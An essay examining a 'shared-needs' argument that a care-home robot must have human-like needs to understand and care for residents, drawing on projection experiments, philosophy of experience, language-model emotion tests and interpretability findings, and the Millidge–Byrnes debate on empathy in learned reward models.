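The political result fits Van Boven and colleagues' model less neatly than they suggest. If the students at the bus stop had first predicted their own reaction, they would have started from a colder estimate than the students in the library. Adjusting both estimates by the same amount for politics would have left a difference between the two groups. But the difference disappeared, which suggests that the students either gave their own reaction almost no weight or didn't predict it at all and drew on general knowledge about winter hikes.

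The students who disagreed with the hiker's politics mostly kept their own thirst out of their judgments of him. This may have made those judgments more accurate, since a student's thirst after eating crisps is no evidence about a hiker. Ignoring their own state would have made the students less accurate only if being cold had taught them something true about the cold. The experiment can't settle whether their judgments got better or worse, because nobody knows what the imaginary hiker felt.

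O'Brien and Ellsworth write in *More Than Skin Deep*, their journal article on the experiments, that the effect "evaporated" for people with opposing views. That may be too strong, because each cell of the table represents only about 30 or 35 students, and thirsty students were still somewhat more likely than the others to pick thirst for a political opponent (37% versus 26%).

The studies closest to replications support the more modest claim that people project more onto those who seem similar, but they don't show that projection stops altogether when the other person seems different. In *Goal projection in public places* (2015), Ahn, Oettingen and Gollwitzer found that commuters who were very keen to catch a certain train projected this goal onto other commuters they saw as similar. In *Projection of Visceral Needs* (2017), they found that thirsty people projected their thirst more when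 they felt generally similar to the other person. Woltin and Yzerbyt (2020) report that people rely on their own style of pursuing goals more when predicting the reactions of members of their own group than when predicting those of outsiders.

Ahn and colleagues also found that thirsty people stopped projecting their thirst once they had drunk something. Everyone needs water all the time, so having that need evidently isn't enough to make someone use it as a model.

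Imagining a bodily state can partly make up for not being in it. Steinmetz, Tausen and Risen (2018), in *Mental Simulation of Visceral States Affects Preferences and Behavior*, found that people who imagined a state such as cold or hunger also projected it onto similar others. But imagined states have weaker effects than real ones. Young (2017), in *Imagining bodily states, like feeling full, can affect our future preferences*, quotes Steinmetz's team as writing that people who have experienced a powerful state such as pain "show surprisingly little ability to vividly recall the state".

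### From chimpanzees to oak trees

Other species differ from us much more than political opponents do. In *Empathy and compassion toward other species decrease with evolutionary divergence time*, Miralles, Raymond and Lecointre (2019) showed online volunteers pairs of photographs from 52 species, including humans, a tick and an oak. They analysed the answers of 2,347 European adults. About half chose the organism whose feelings or emotions they felt better able to understand, and the others chose which they would save if both were in danger of death. A species' score was the proportion of its pairings in which people chose it.

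Empathy scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.91. They were lower the longer ago a species' ancestors had separated from ours, levelling off at about 600 million years. Scores for saving a life followed a similar but shallower curve, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.87. But people were much less willing to save the tick than expected from its empathy score, and more willing to save the oak and the great white shark.

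All 52 species need energy and water, so needs this general can't explain the gradient. More specific needs might, because a chimpanzee needs company and a scallop presumably doesn't. But outward appearance also becomes less human with evolutionary distance, so the most useful cases are species whose appearance doesn't match their needs or their relatedness to us. The scallop is a mollusc like the snail, and its needs are probably similar to a snail's. Sea squirts are more closely related to us than snails or beetles are. Yet bivalves such as the scallop, along with sea squirts and starfish-like animals, scored about as low as plants and fungi. None of these animals has an obvious head. Miralles and colleagues conclude that people respond to the number of outward features they recognize as like their own.

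This reading is plausible, partly because the volunteers saw only photographs, so a need could influence their choice only if it was visible or they already knew about it. But the survey can't show whether shared looks or readable expressions mattered, because a head with eyes and a mouth provides both. Separating these effects would require testing something, such as a robot, that has a human-like face but never moves it, or that has no face but gives signals people have learned to read.

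The survey also measured how well people felt they understood an animal, without checking whether they were right. Forcing people to choose may have exaggerated the gradient. Discover's *The Complex Ways Humans Empathize With Other Animals* describes research in which people favoured humans when they had to choose between humans and koalas, but were willing to empathize with koalas when the two weren't in competition. The gradient might also be different outside Europe. CNRS (2022), the French national research organization, raises the question of ethnic variation. It also lists a study of people with autism, whose ratings of their own empathy differed from other people's mostly when the empathy was for humans. Autistic people need food, rest and an uninjured body as much as anyone, so differences in those needs can't explain that result.

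These experiments don't refute premise 2, since no participant simulated a state they couldn't have. But they do make human-like needs look less promising as a way to give a robot understanding. Suppose an engineer gives the care-home robot a hunger that works like ours, except that it returns every two hours. The robot now resembles the residents closely enough to use itself as the model, so it wakes the man at three in the morning to feed him, whereas a robot with no hunger would have had to look up the mealtimes.

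## Understanding another without using oneself as the model

A care worker who has never lost a husband still expects a new widow to sleep badly. She may be imagining the loss of her own husband, or she may just know that bereaved people often sleep badly. In the second case, she infers the widow's state from general knowledge of how situations, expressions and behaviour go together. Such inference is the main alternative to self-simulation. According to premise 4 of the shared-needs argument, neither it nor any other alternative can give a good enough understanding of human needs.

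### From situations to feelings and back

According to *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (2024), reasoning about emotions requires a rich causal theory of how emotions relate to mental states and contexts. The theory is intuitive, so people can use it without being able to state it. Much of it concerns appraisal, which is how someone judges an event against what she wants. News that the care home is closing might dismay a resident who has friends there and cheer one who has always wanted to leave. An observer who knows what each resident wants can predict both reactions without imagining herself in either resident's place.

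People also reason from emotions back to situations. *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (2025) gives the example of seeing John cry and working out what might have happened to him. Suppose a resident has gone quiet, and the robot rates grief and tiredness as equally likely causes. If grieving residents leave breakfast untouched half the time and tired ones do so one time in ten, an untouched breakfast makes grief five times as likely as tiredness. The robot could get both frequencies from the home's records.

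Inference avoids trigger mismatch because the robot doesn't start from what would affect it. But the robot's conclusions are only as good as its general knowledge, and a true generalization may not fit a particular person. Most widows grieve, but one whose marriage was miserable may feel relieved. Simulation would also require knowing about the marriage. The bigger difficulty is how a machine could acquire enough general knowledge.

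### Yudkowsky's separate model

In *Sympathetic Minds*, Yudkowsky argues that humans had little choice but to use their own brains as models of other people, whereas an AI would have other options. A person in a dark room can't use her visual cortex to improve her hearing, but a computer can immediately move its resources from one task to another. An AI could therefore understand a human without becoming like one. It could run a separate model of the human, using algorithms different from its own if those fit humans better, and keep the model's data apart from its own state.

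Modeling others separately from oneself would prevent some mistakes people make, such as projecting their own tiredness onto someone who is rested. A robot with a separate model of people wouldn't expect the residents to be less hungry just because its own battery was full.

The argument assumes that the AI can find an accurate model. Spare computing power would let it run a model of a human once it had one, but the human brain is as complicated for an AI to explain as for us. The AI would need either a far better way of searching for theories or a great deal of evidence about people. Yudkowsky also assumes that running the separate model doesn't count as the AI itself being in a human-like state. If the model were detailed enough, something in it might work just as grief does, and it would be unclear whether the grief belonged to the AI. The engineer's separate grief module raised the same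 problem for premise 2.

Yudkowsky's essay leaves out the possibility that humans could tell the machine how they feel. People have been describing their feelings to one another for thousands of years, so nobody has to build a theory of other minds from scratch. The patients who had never felt pain seem to have learned this way that dentists' drills hurt. The essay also doesn't discuss whether an AI that could model grief would know what grief is like. Yudkowsky deliberately treats caring separately. He uses "empathy" for predicting another mind by using one's own and "sympathy" for hurting when someone else hurts, and he expects an AI to be able to predict people without either.

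### Language models on tests of emotional understanding

Language models learn to predict text, most of which people wrote. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models, including ChatGPT-4 and DeepSeek V3, five tests that psychologists had designed for people. In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker must choose whether Alfonso most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. In another, a colleague who has just lost his job starts crying ten minutes before the test-taker's next meeting. The models took each test ten times.

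| What the test asks | Language models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Which emotion a short situation causes, or what caused an emotion | 78% | 60% |
| Which two emotions a person in a longer story feels | 85% | 67% |
| What an upset person should do | 78% | 52% |
| How to think about one's own upsetting situation at work | 86% | 56% |
| How to respond to someone else's emotion at work | 75% | 45% |

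Overall, the models scored 81% and people 56%. The human scores came from the studies that originally validated the tests, mostly with students.

The models might have seen some of the questions before, since the full lists for three of the tests are available online. But copyright prevents the questions on handling one's own emotions at work from being reprinted, and the models' lead there was as large as on any other test. ChatGPT-4 could also write new questions. People found 88% of its scenarios not very similar to any of the originals, and the new tests were about as hard as the old ones on average (63% correct against 62%), though people scored 93% on one of ChatGPT's versions and 47% on another.

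The characters are fictional, so experts or psychological theories decide which answers are correct. The human average therefore doesn't mean that people misread each other 44% of the time. For Alfonso, the correct answer comes from a theory of appraisal. Anyone who has learned the theory has an advantage on a test like this, and a language model probably has learned it. The test is therefore weaker evidence about how well a model would understand an actual widow. Watanabe and colleagues' study gave physiotherapists a better test in this respect, because the researchers had asked the patients what they felt.

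Questions that were easier for people also tended to be easier for the models (a correlation of 0.46). Schlegel and colleagues say this suggests that people and models may use the cues in the text similarly. Another possible explanation is that some questions are clearer than others, which would help any competent reader, whether they simulated the characters or reasoned about them.

Models have done less well in later tests. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, tested nine models, including GPT-5, with 480 items in English and Chinese. The models did worst at recognizing emotions that people were hiding. In English, the best score was 38% for hidden emotions and 60% for apparent ones. In one scenario, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature, and the junior asks, "So do you have any specific suggestions?"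 Most models answered that the junior felt aggrieved, but the answer key gave aversion or dissatisfaction. A human reader might well agree with the models, so some of the low score may come from questions with more than one defensible answer.

The models that recognized emotions best were not the best to talk to. GPT-5 came second of nine on the questions with right answers, in both languages, but eighth in English conversation and last in Chinese. In one conversation, a woman had cooked an anniversary dinner, and her husband came home late with no gift, though he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings and then offered frameworks for communicating with him. Another model, Doubao, stated the hurt she had only implied. GPT-5 may also have recognized the hurt but handled it badly. The results can't rule this out, because the tests of recognition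 and conversation used different material. Either way, a robot that scored well on emotion tests could still be poor company for the widow.

Speech seems to be harder for the models than text. On the spoken test in *EmoS* (2026), people averaged 84.8 out of 100, compared with 54.1 for GPT-4o-Audio, 53.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 26.4 for guessing. A robot in a care home would often have to rely on voices. Stronger models now exist, so the gap may have narrowed.

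The results count against premise 4 for states that people often describe in words, such as grief at a death or relief at a bully's departure. They are weaker evidence against it for states that people hide or rarely describe. The patients who couldn't feel pain had a similar weakness, since they underrated the pain in filmed accidents in which nobody reacted. Someone who learns about feelings from what others say and show is likely to do worse without those cues.

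### Does a language model have a human-like self?

Language models may understand people by simulating them after all. They learn from text in which human fear and grief appear constantly, but their own needs for power and processors don't. If training on this text gives a model something like a human self, it could use that self to simulate us, whatever its hardware needs.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, examined the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for evidence about its emotions. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, recorded its activity as it processed the stories, and averaged that activity for each emotion. They then subtracted what all the emotions had in common and called the remaining pattern for each one an emotion vector. The "sad" vector became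 active when a user wrote that his dog had died that morning, although the message didn't mention sadness.

The vectors also respond to more than a user's stated feelings. In one test, a user wrote that he felt great after taking Tylenol and wanted more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 milligrams to a dangerous 8,000, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later stages of processing. The user wasn't terrified, so the vector was evidently responding to the danger he was in. Similarly, Adam Smith's onlooker feels anguish for a madman who is laughing and singing.

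There are two main pieces of evidence for a human-like self. The first is how the emotion vectors are arranged. The main dimension along which they vary correlates with how pleasant people say the emotions are (0.81), and another correlates with how intense they are (0.66). Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, because even a simple analysis of emotion words might give the same result. A model could represent human emotions accurately without having any itself.

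The other, stronger piece of evidence is that the vectors affect what the model chooses when it speaks as the AI assistant, even though they came from stories about fictional characters. The researchers asked it to choose between pairs of activities while they strengthened one vector on some of the descriptions. Strengthening "blissful" made the model more likely to choose those activities, and strengthening "hostile" made it less likely. So the model partly reuses its representations of other people's emotions to decide what its own character prefers. Goldman's account of simulation also involves reuse, but he has people applying their own decision-making to others, whereas the model seems to apply its representations of others to its own character.

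The model also represents the emotions of whoever is speaking in much the same way, whether the speaker is the user, the assistant or an invented "Person 1". It has a second set of representations for the other party in the conversation, and the two sets are almost unrelated. On the perception-action account, we would expect more overlap between an observer's own state and the one she perceives. The model doesn't seem to represent the assistant in any special way, so the assistant looks more like one of many characters the model can write than a self that understands others by comparing them with itself.

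The model doesn't seem to stay in an emotional state either. The researchers looked for an internal signal that tracked a character's mood throughout a conversation and found no convincing one. The model may not need one, because it can look back at earlier text when a mood becomes relevant. A hungry person stays hungry while talking about football, and gets hungrier as the conversation goes on, but a language model that describes hunger well has no store that runs down as it does so. The researchers presume that the model also represents hunger and physical discomfort, but they studied only emotions.

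One of their examples reverses the care-home robot's method. The robot was supposed to understand human hunger by comparing it to a low battery. In the example, the model produced text about having used 501,000 tokens (the pieces of text it reads and writes) of a limited budget during a long programming session, and its "desperate" vector became active. The model was running short of tokens and apparently responded with a concept of desperation that it had learned from people. This is a single example, which the researchers chose from the transcripts where the vector was most active.

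The researchers stress that none of these findings shows that the model feels anything. But the shared-needs argument faces a problem whether or not the model has a human-like self. If it does, then it can have states that work somewhat as grief does, and it hardly matters that its hardware needs electricity rather than food. If it doesn't, then it answers questions about grief without self-simulation, and premise 4 says no other method works well enough. A defender of the argument could correctly point out that the training text came from people with human needs, so the model is borrowing their understanding, but the argument was that the *machine* must have such needs.

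The defender's best reply is probably that nobody can learn what grief is like from a description, so the model's understanding isn't good enough, however many questions it answers correctly.

### What a description may leave out

Nagel's *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974) gives the classic version of this objection. Bats find their way by sonar, which is unlike any human sense. Someone can imagine having webbed arms and hanging upside down in an attic all day, but this tells him only what it would be like for *him* to behave as a bat does. He wants to know what it is like for the bat, but he can draw only on his own experience to imagine it. Nagel concludes that we can form no more than a "schematic conception" of a bat's experience. We can say that bats feel some versions of pain, fear and hunger, but not how these feel to a bat.

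Nagel thinks that the more two beings differ, the harder it is for one to know what the other's experience is like, and that this difficulty exists between humans too. He says he can't know what experience is like for someone deaf and blind from birth. He also imagines Martians trying to understand us, who might or might not share our concept of appetite. The care-home robot would be in the Martians' position. It might understand hunger schematically, as a want that grows without food and fades after eating, but it wouldn't know how hunger feels.

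The philosopher Frank Jackson made a related point with the story of Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. As Cath tells it in *Knowing What It Is Like*, Mary knows every physical truth about colour vision, but when she leaves and first sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. Jackson concluded that not all truths are physical, though he later retracted the argument, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*. The shared-needs argument doesn't depend on his conclusion, only on the claims that books couldn't have taught Mary what red looks like and that books about grief can't teach a robot what grief is like.

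L. A. Paul replaced Jackson's scientist with an "ordinary Mary", who knows only as much about colour vision as most people do. Paul is mainly interested in transformative experiences, such as having a first child, which teach someone what she couldn't have known beforehand and can also change what she wants. On this view, a childless friend can't fully know what parenthood will be like, however many parents she talks to. If bereavement is transformative too, a care worker who has never lost anyone close doesn't know what it is like either. If the objection rules out the robot for lacking this knowledge, it must also rule out the care worker, yet most people would still trust her to look after the widow. A defender of the objection could reply that she at least knows what some smaller losses are like, while the robot has never lost anything it minded losing.

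Lewis (1983), in his postscript to *Mad Pain and Martian Pain*, agrees that lessons can't teach anyone what an experience is like, but denies that the inexperienced are missing any information. For example, someone who has tasted Vegemite, a yeast spread, can recognize the taste, imagine it, and predict whether he would eat a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. Lewis says these abilities are all there is to knowing what the experience is like. In *What Experience Teaches* (1988), he lists them as the abilities to remember, imagine and recognize the experience.

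Lewis describes a machine with two parts to show how someone could have all the information and still lack the abilities. One part stores facts, reasons with them and answers questions. The other makes a template of any pattern it is shown and uses the template to recognize the pattern later. If the machine stored a complete description of a pattern it had never been shown, it would still have no template for that pattern, because nothing in it turns descriptions into templates. Being shown the pattern would give it a new ability but no new information. Lewis suggests that people may be rather like this machine.

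Language models fit the description only partly. The model that Sofroniew and colleagues studied had learned about sadness from text, yet it could detect sadness in a message that didn't name it. In effect, it had used descriptions to make a template for recognizing accounts of sadness, which is different from being able to recognize the feeling in oneself.

Lewis also allows that someone could know what Vegemite tastes like without eating any, if traces of the experience were produced in him artificially. Experience would then be the usual source of the abilities, but not the only possible one. Installing such traces in a machine might be easier than giving it a human body, though nobody knows what traces of grief in a robot would consist of.

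Some philosophers think Lewis hasn't answered Jackson. *Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten* argues that bringing in abilities doesn't help, because we still have to look at Mary's case and decide whether she learns a fact. This dispute matters less for the care home than for the philosophy of mind. If Jackson's original argument was right, there is a fact about the widow that the robot doesn't know, whereas if Lewis is right, the robot might know every fact about her and still be unable to imagine her grief. Either way, premise 4 also needs the claim that nobody can understand her well enough without whatever the robot lacks.

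Cath takes a middle position, on which knowledge of what an experience is like comes in degrees and people can gain part of it from sources such as testimony, even about lives very different from their own. A friend who has listened to the widow for months does seem to know more about what bereavement is like than a stranger does, although neither has been widowed. If Cath is right, a machine's ignorance may also be a matter of degree. However, the friend can connect what she hears with losses of her own, and it is unclear how much testimony could teach a listener with nothing to connect it to.

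### Obstacles to an empathic machine

*In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather, 2021) argues that AI can't provide the empathy that patients need from doctors and nurses. On this view, AI may become quite good at representing people's emotions, but it would lack clinical empathy, in which a clinician's own emotional response guides her as she imagines what a particular moment is like for a particular patient.

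The paper cites evidence that such empathy improves treatment. Patients drop anxious hints about their symptoms and say more once they sense that the doctor is responding. They are more likely to follow the advice of a doctor who seems genuinely worried about them. They also cope better with a cancer diagnosis if they felt the doctor was empathetic in discussing it. In each case, the benefit depends on what the patient perceives in the doctor.

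Montemayor and colleagues reach a conclusion close to that of the shared-needs argument, but they argue for it differently. They reject premise 1 because they don't think that empathy is imagining what one would feel in the other's situation. Following Wittgenstein, they point out that people don't find out that they are sad by noticing that their heads are hanging. So people don't normally infer another's sadness by comparing the other's drooping head with their own either. Their emotions respond first and guide what they imagine. Montemayor and colleagues believe that AI can only infer emotions from signs like a drooping head, and so can't empathize.

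They also say that their argument doesn't depend on whether machines have conscious feelings. The patient has to feel something to benefit, but the person giving empathy doesn't need to be in any special conscious state. Her attention to the patient does have to come from wanting to help. In their view, an AI has no such motive, so if it does the right thing for a patient, it does so by accident.

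The claim about inference looks weaker now than it did in 2021. Language models don't compare a user's words with observations of their own behaviour. The "sad" vector responds directly to the dead dog. This may not be the emotional resonance the authors have in mind, but it isn't the procedure they said AI would be limited to. It also seems wrong to call every success of a machine without motives accidental. If designers train a robot to detect when residents are in pain, and it does so reliably in new cases, its success is no more accidental than a smoke alarm's. The authors could fairly reply that a smoke alarm doesn't care about anyone, but then the obstacle is a lack of motivation, which a better understanding of patients wouldn't remove.

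Other writers reply that AI doesn't need to feel anything to be useful. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* argues that critics who require feeling hold AI to a stricter standard than health care usually does, since empathy there typically means understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding. This works against those critics, but not against Montemayor and colleagues, who require attention and motivation instead of feeling.

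*In praise of empathic AI* sets aside whether AI really empathizes and asks when its expressions of empathy help people. It cites a study in which health professionals compared answers to medical questions posted on an internet forum and preferred ChatGPT's to those of verified doctors. Because the professionals weren't the patients, the study can't show whether patients would tell a machine more about their symptoms or be more likely to take their medicine.

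*What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) suggests that the answer depends on the AI's job. An AI assistant that helps with practical care may not need to make anyone feel cared for, but patients who feel cared for tend to do better in psychotherapy and in long-term treatment for chronic illness. By this standard, the robot could bring the hungry man his sandwich without any of the qualities Montemayor and colleagues describe, but it might not be able to comfort the widow.

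If the widow believed the robot was worried about her, she might well feel comforted. Montemayor and colleagues think comforting her this way would be deceptive, and they worry that hospitals short of money would come to expect less empathy from their human staff. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* (2024) similarly calls it untruthful for an AI to respond as if it shared an emotion. These are good reasons for a robot not to pretend, and it could tell her plainly that it has never grieved. But they don't show that it fails to understand her.

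*Why care resists coding* (2026) describes care as an embodied practice grounded in mutual vulnerability, and it objects mainly to AI that replaces human contact with patients. Current medical AI isn't vulnerable in this way. But mutual vulnerability doesn't obviously require similar needs, since a shepherd and his dog can depend on each other for different things.

### Predicting, knowing what it is like, and grasping that it matters

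"Understanding" another person's state can mean at least three things in these debates. The first is predicting the state, which includes knowing what causes it and what the person will do. The second is knowing what the state is like. The third is grasping that it matters, meaning that it is good or bad for the person in it.

Care needs some prediction to do any good. A neighbour who wants to help a widow but doesn't know what would upset her may hurt her by giving her late husband's shoes to charity, even though the neighbour does care about her. Inference is best at prediction, and language models are already good at predicting many of the states that people describe.

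Knowing what another's state is like seems less necessary for care. Someone who rescues injured bats can't imagine what sonar is like and has only a rough idea of a bat's hunger, yet she cares enough to get up in the night to feed them. Smith's man can care about a woman in labour, and Batson's passer-by about an unconscious accident victim, whose state isn't like anything. Care therefore doesn't always require this knowledge, but the knowledge can make care more sensitive, particularly when the other person can't or won't explain what is wrong. It may also help the carer notice a problem.

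It is harder to grasp that a state matters without using oneself as the model. A robot might predict the widow's tears accurately but regard them as a forecaster regards rain. Yudkowsky's paperclip maker understands human misery in this way. A robot could also learn to label grief "very bad for humans" without treating the label as a reason to do anything.

This leaves the shared-needs argument with a narrower claim: nothing can matter to a robot for someone else's sake unless something matters to it for its own sake. The claim has some appeal, because people with pain asymbolia can report being in pain without being distressed by it, and a robot's knowledge of human pain might be similarly detached. But even if the claim is true, it requires only that some states be better or worse for the robot, and those states wouldn't have to resemble hunger or grief. The bat rescuer has never hung upside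 down in an attic, but she has been cold and hungry, and perhaps that is enough for her to see that hunger is bad for a bat.

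## What turns a model of another's need into care

A robot in a care home could predict that a man will be hungry by noon and still have no reason to bring him lunch. Premise 5 of the shared-needs argument holds that caring about someone depends on understanding what he needs or sharing what he feels. Neither guarantees care. Yudkowsky's paperclip maker understands people without caring about them, and a mourner overcome by someone else's grief may leave the room instead of helping. So something has to turn a model of another's need into a motive to help, and premise 5 is plausible only if this step requires understanding or shared feeling.

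### Imagining her feelings and imagining one's own

Batson, Early and Salvarani (1997), in *Perspective-Taking*, compared imagining how another person feels with imagining how one would feel in that person's place, two things people often confuse. Undergraduates listened to what they took to be a pilot radio interview with a young woman in serious need. The researchers told a third of them to stay objective, a third to imagine how she felt, and a third to imagine how they would feel in her situation. Students who imagined her feelings reported empathic concern, while those who imagined themselves in her situation reported both empathic concern and personal distress.

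The difference matters because a listener can end her own distress by switching off the radio, which does nothing for the young woman. However, the students only rated their emotions, and the researchers inferred the likely motives from other work. The researchers also told the objective group not to get caught up in what the young woman had been through, so that group may have held back concern they would otherwise have felt. The comparison between the two groups that used their imagination doesn't have this problem.

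Concern may still involve self-simulation. Students who imagine how the young woman feels may be running their own minds with her circumstances and character as inputs, as in Smith's change of persons. The experiment suggests that including one's own reactions when imagining another's situation adds distress. The responses of Lamm and colleagues' volunteers, who looked at needles and cotton swabs, fit this pattern.

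Imagining oneself in someone's place may also improve behaviour less than moralists have hoped. In *As you would have them do unto you*, Batson, Lishner and colleagues let participants assign themselves and another person to two tasks, one clearly more desirable than the other. Imagining themselves in the other's place did little to make them act more morally. Presumably both people wanted the better task, so their wants were nearly identical, yet this didn't make the choosers generous.

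### Nichols's concern mechanism

Nichols argues that altruistic motivation combines recognition of distress with a separate concern mechanism. In Batson's experiments, people who felt a lot of concern tended to help even when they could easily leave. If they had wanted only to end a distress they had caught from someone else, they would have left when that was easier than helping. Their motive seems to depend on the thought that the other person is suffering, which can stay with them after they leave.

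Helping doesn't seem to require much understanding of what others think. Toddlers try to comfort people well before they can pass standard tests of whether they understand what others believe. Autistic children often fail those tests but still respond to other people's distress. People with psychopathic traits can usually pass them, yet they respond less. If Nichols is right, the robot would need a way to tell that the widow is in distress and something that makes this judgment move it to act, but it wouldn't need to know what grief is like.

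One objection is that the term "concern mechanism" mostly names what we wanted to explain. Nichols leaves open whether the mechanism produces a distinct feeling of sympathy or a distress similar to the other person's. If it produces similar distress, the account again includes shared feeling, and de Waal would have little to object to.

The evidence from psychopathy is also hard to interpret, because psychopaths may differ from other people in more than their lack of concern for others. The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2023) points out in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* that they tend to have blunted emotions in general, take pathological risks and learn poorly from punishment. If even their own bad outcomes matter less to them, concern for others may draw on whatever makes one's own pain bad. That would support the narrower version of the shared-needs argument,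 on which something must first matter to a robot for its own sake.

Nichols's mechanism also seems to have too narrow an input, since Batson's unconscious accident victim isn't in distress. Batson's definition in *These Things Called Empathy* avoids this by tying concern to "the perceived welfare of someone in need", so an observer has to judge that the victim is badly off but doesn't have to judge that she feels bad.

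### Infants, animals and the dead

A parent who gets up at night for a newborn is looking after someone whose needs are partly unlike her own. She doesn't need winding after a meal and can't remember ever needing it. Often she can't tell from the crying whether the baby is hungry, tired or in pain, so she tries one remedy after another. Her care comes before any detailed understanding and is the reason she acquires some. A defender of premise 5 can correctly reply that she understands from the start that something is wrong, but a robot could also work that out from the crying.

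Parents may be a special case, since evolution presumably gave them dedicated tendencies to look after their young. That doesn't explain why people care for pet fish. A fishkeeper who worries about the salt level in her tank is concerned about a need that she lacks and probably can't imagine having. Likeness does seem to affect how readily people care about animals, as the survey of 52 species found, but the fishkeeper's concern shows that people can care without it.

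Care for the dead is a harder case. Suppose a widow chooses her husband's favourite hymn for his funeral although she has always disliked it. She does it for his sake, but he feels nothing, and philosophers disagree about whether anything can still be good or bad for him. If nothing can, her concern may rest on a mistake, or it may be for the man he was. Either way, she isn't sharing a feeling he has now. But she did share his feelings for forty years, so even if care can continue without shared feeling, the case leaves open whether it can begin without it.

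These cases are strong evidence against premise 5 if it means that care always requires shared feeling. They hardly count against the weaker reading, because each carer has some idea of what would be good for the other.

Some critics of empathy would welcome doing without shared feeling. Prinz, in *Against Empathy*, denies that empathy is a necessary cause of moral judgment or the force that motivates it, and thinks concern does only slightly better. The psychologist Paul Bloom's talk of the same title (Carnegie Council, 2016) similarly describes empathy as capricious and capable of leading to cruelty. Both are mainly interested in what makes people judge and act well, and their arguments don't explain how to give a robot concern.

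### Whether care comes free with learning

Millidge argues that nobody has to build a mechanism for concern, because the basic form of empathy is a side effect of how mammals learn.

1. A brain learns a *world model*, a compressed internal description of what is going on, by predicting what its senses will deliver.
2. It receives rewards and punishments in only a few of the situations that this model can describe. It therefore learns a *reward model*, which estimates how good or bad any situation would be, including imagined ones.
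3. An efficient world model describes an action or a state in much the same way whoever is in it. Keeping one concept of hunger for oneself and another for everybody else would take at least twice the storage and twice the data.
4. The reward model gives similar estimates for situations with similar descriptions.
5. So a brain that has learned that its own hunger is bad will also rate someone else's hunger as bad, and will plan accordingly, even if only its own states have ever rewarded or punished it.

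On this theory, concern for others starts as a mistake, in which an agent applies to others a value estimate it learned for itself. Millidge contrasts mammals with AIXI, a theoretical agent that can look up the exact value of any outcome. AIXI could model human minds extremely well but would have no empathy, because it has no learned estimate to misapply.

The theory predicts that empathy declines gradually as the other becomes less similar, and that nearly all mammals have some empathy. Both predictions look roughly right. But the perception-action account makes the same predictions, and Millidge describes the two theories as very similar, so we can't tell from this evidence whether empathy arises as a by-product.

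The theory offers some hope that AIs could empathize with humans. An advanced AI will probably learn from human text and work in environments that humans made, so it may come to describe human experiences much as it describes its own. But Millidge warns that its embodiment is likely to be very different from ours. It would run across a data centre and interact directly with the internet, whereas a human has a two-legged body and a small brain that nobody can copy. A commenter on the essay worried that an AI without our physiology would lack the "common currency" that lets people empathize. Millidge replied that much depends on whether the AI comes to think of itself as close to humans, which its training data and methods would influence.

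On this theory, the machine has to describe its own state and the other's in similar ways, but the needs themselves can differ. A robot that described both low battery and hunger as "running out of energy" might extend its estimate from one to the other despite their differences. It would have more trouble with the widow, because nothing it had been punished for would have a description close to that of her state.

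### Tofu and feta

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2024), in *Against empathy-by-default*, thinks the argument is obviously flawed. Tofu and feta look similar, and people eat both with a fork. A child who loves tofu may expect to like feta when she first sees it, but only until her first bite. Liking tofu doesn't make adults like feta. Similarly, my eating tofu resembles my friend Ahmed's eating tofu, but only my own eating fills me up. A world model good enough to make useful predictions has to distinguish the two, and each time Ahmed eats and I taste nothing, my reward model learns to value them differently.

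To illustrate the disagreement with numbers, suppose the care-home robot receives a reward of −1 when its own energy is low and 0 otherwise. Its reward model adds a score for "energy is low", a score for "this is me" and a constant. At first the robot has encountered only its own states. It then meets the residents, sees all four situations (itself or a resident, with low energy or without) equally often, and adjusts the scores to minimize its squared errors. The last column is for a robot that also has a separate score for the combination of low energy and being itself.

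| Situation | Actual reward | Estimate before meeting residents | Estimate afterwards, adding scores only | Estimate afterwards, with the combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot low on energy | −1 | −1 | −0.75 | −1 |
| Robot not low | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Resident low on energy | 0 | −1 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Resident not low | 0 | 0 | +0.25 | 0 |

Before the robot meets the residents, it treats the man's hunger as exactly as bad as its own low battery. This is Millidge's spillover. Experience removes three quarters of the effect. The rest remains only because the simple reward model can't represent "low and mine" as a separate case, which also makes the robot misjudge its own situation. With a slightly better reward model, the robot stops caring altogether.

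Byrnes concedes that a baby who likes hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else hugged. He also concedes that the overlap in *meaning* lasts, since thinking about Ahmed's tofu and thinking about mine must both involve the idea of tofu. He thinks this overlap may be an ingredient in whatever evolved mechanism makes people care, but that it doesn't produce care by itself.

Byrnes had raised the objection earlier, in the comments under Millidge's essay, using chocolate as the example. Millidge answered that people do lose some of their empathy through repeated exposure. Where they don't, the brain might pass the spillover to another region, which works out whether the other is a friend or an enemy and issues a real reward or penalty. Byrnes considers this a vague version of his own view. Millidge also agreed with other readers that strong optimization would probably eliminate the effect,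 but he thinks designers could use and strengthen it. The two now disagree mostly about how useful the spillover is as a starting point.

A reader of Byrnes suggested another way for concern to last. Young children depend on the people around them, so other people's well-being predicts their own, and they could learn to value it without making a mistake. Byrnes replied that people drop what they learned in childhood once their situation changes. He wasn't allowed to drive as a child, but he started driving without hesitation when he was old enough. The reader answered that being nice continues to benefit people in almost every environment. That may be true, but someone who is nice only for the benefits doesn't care about others for their sake. A robot that had learned to help only because helping benefited it would have no reason to help a resident who could do nothing for it.

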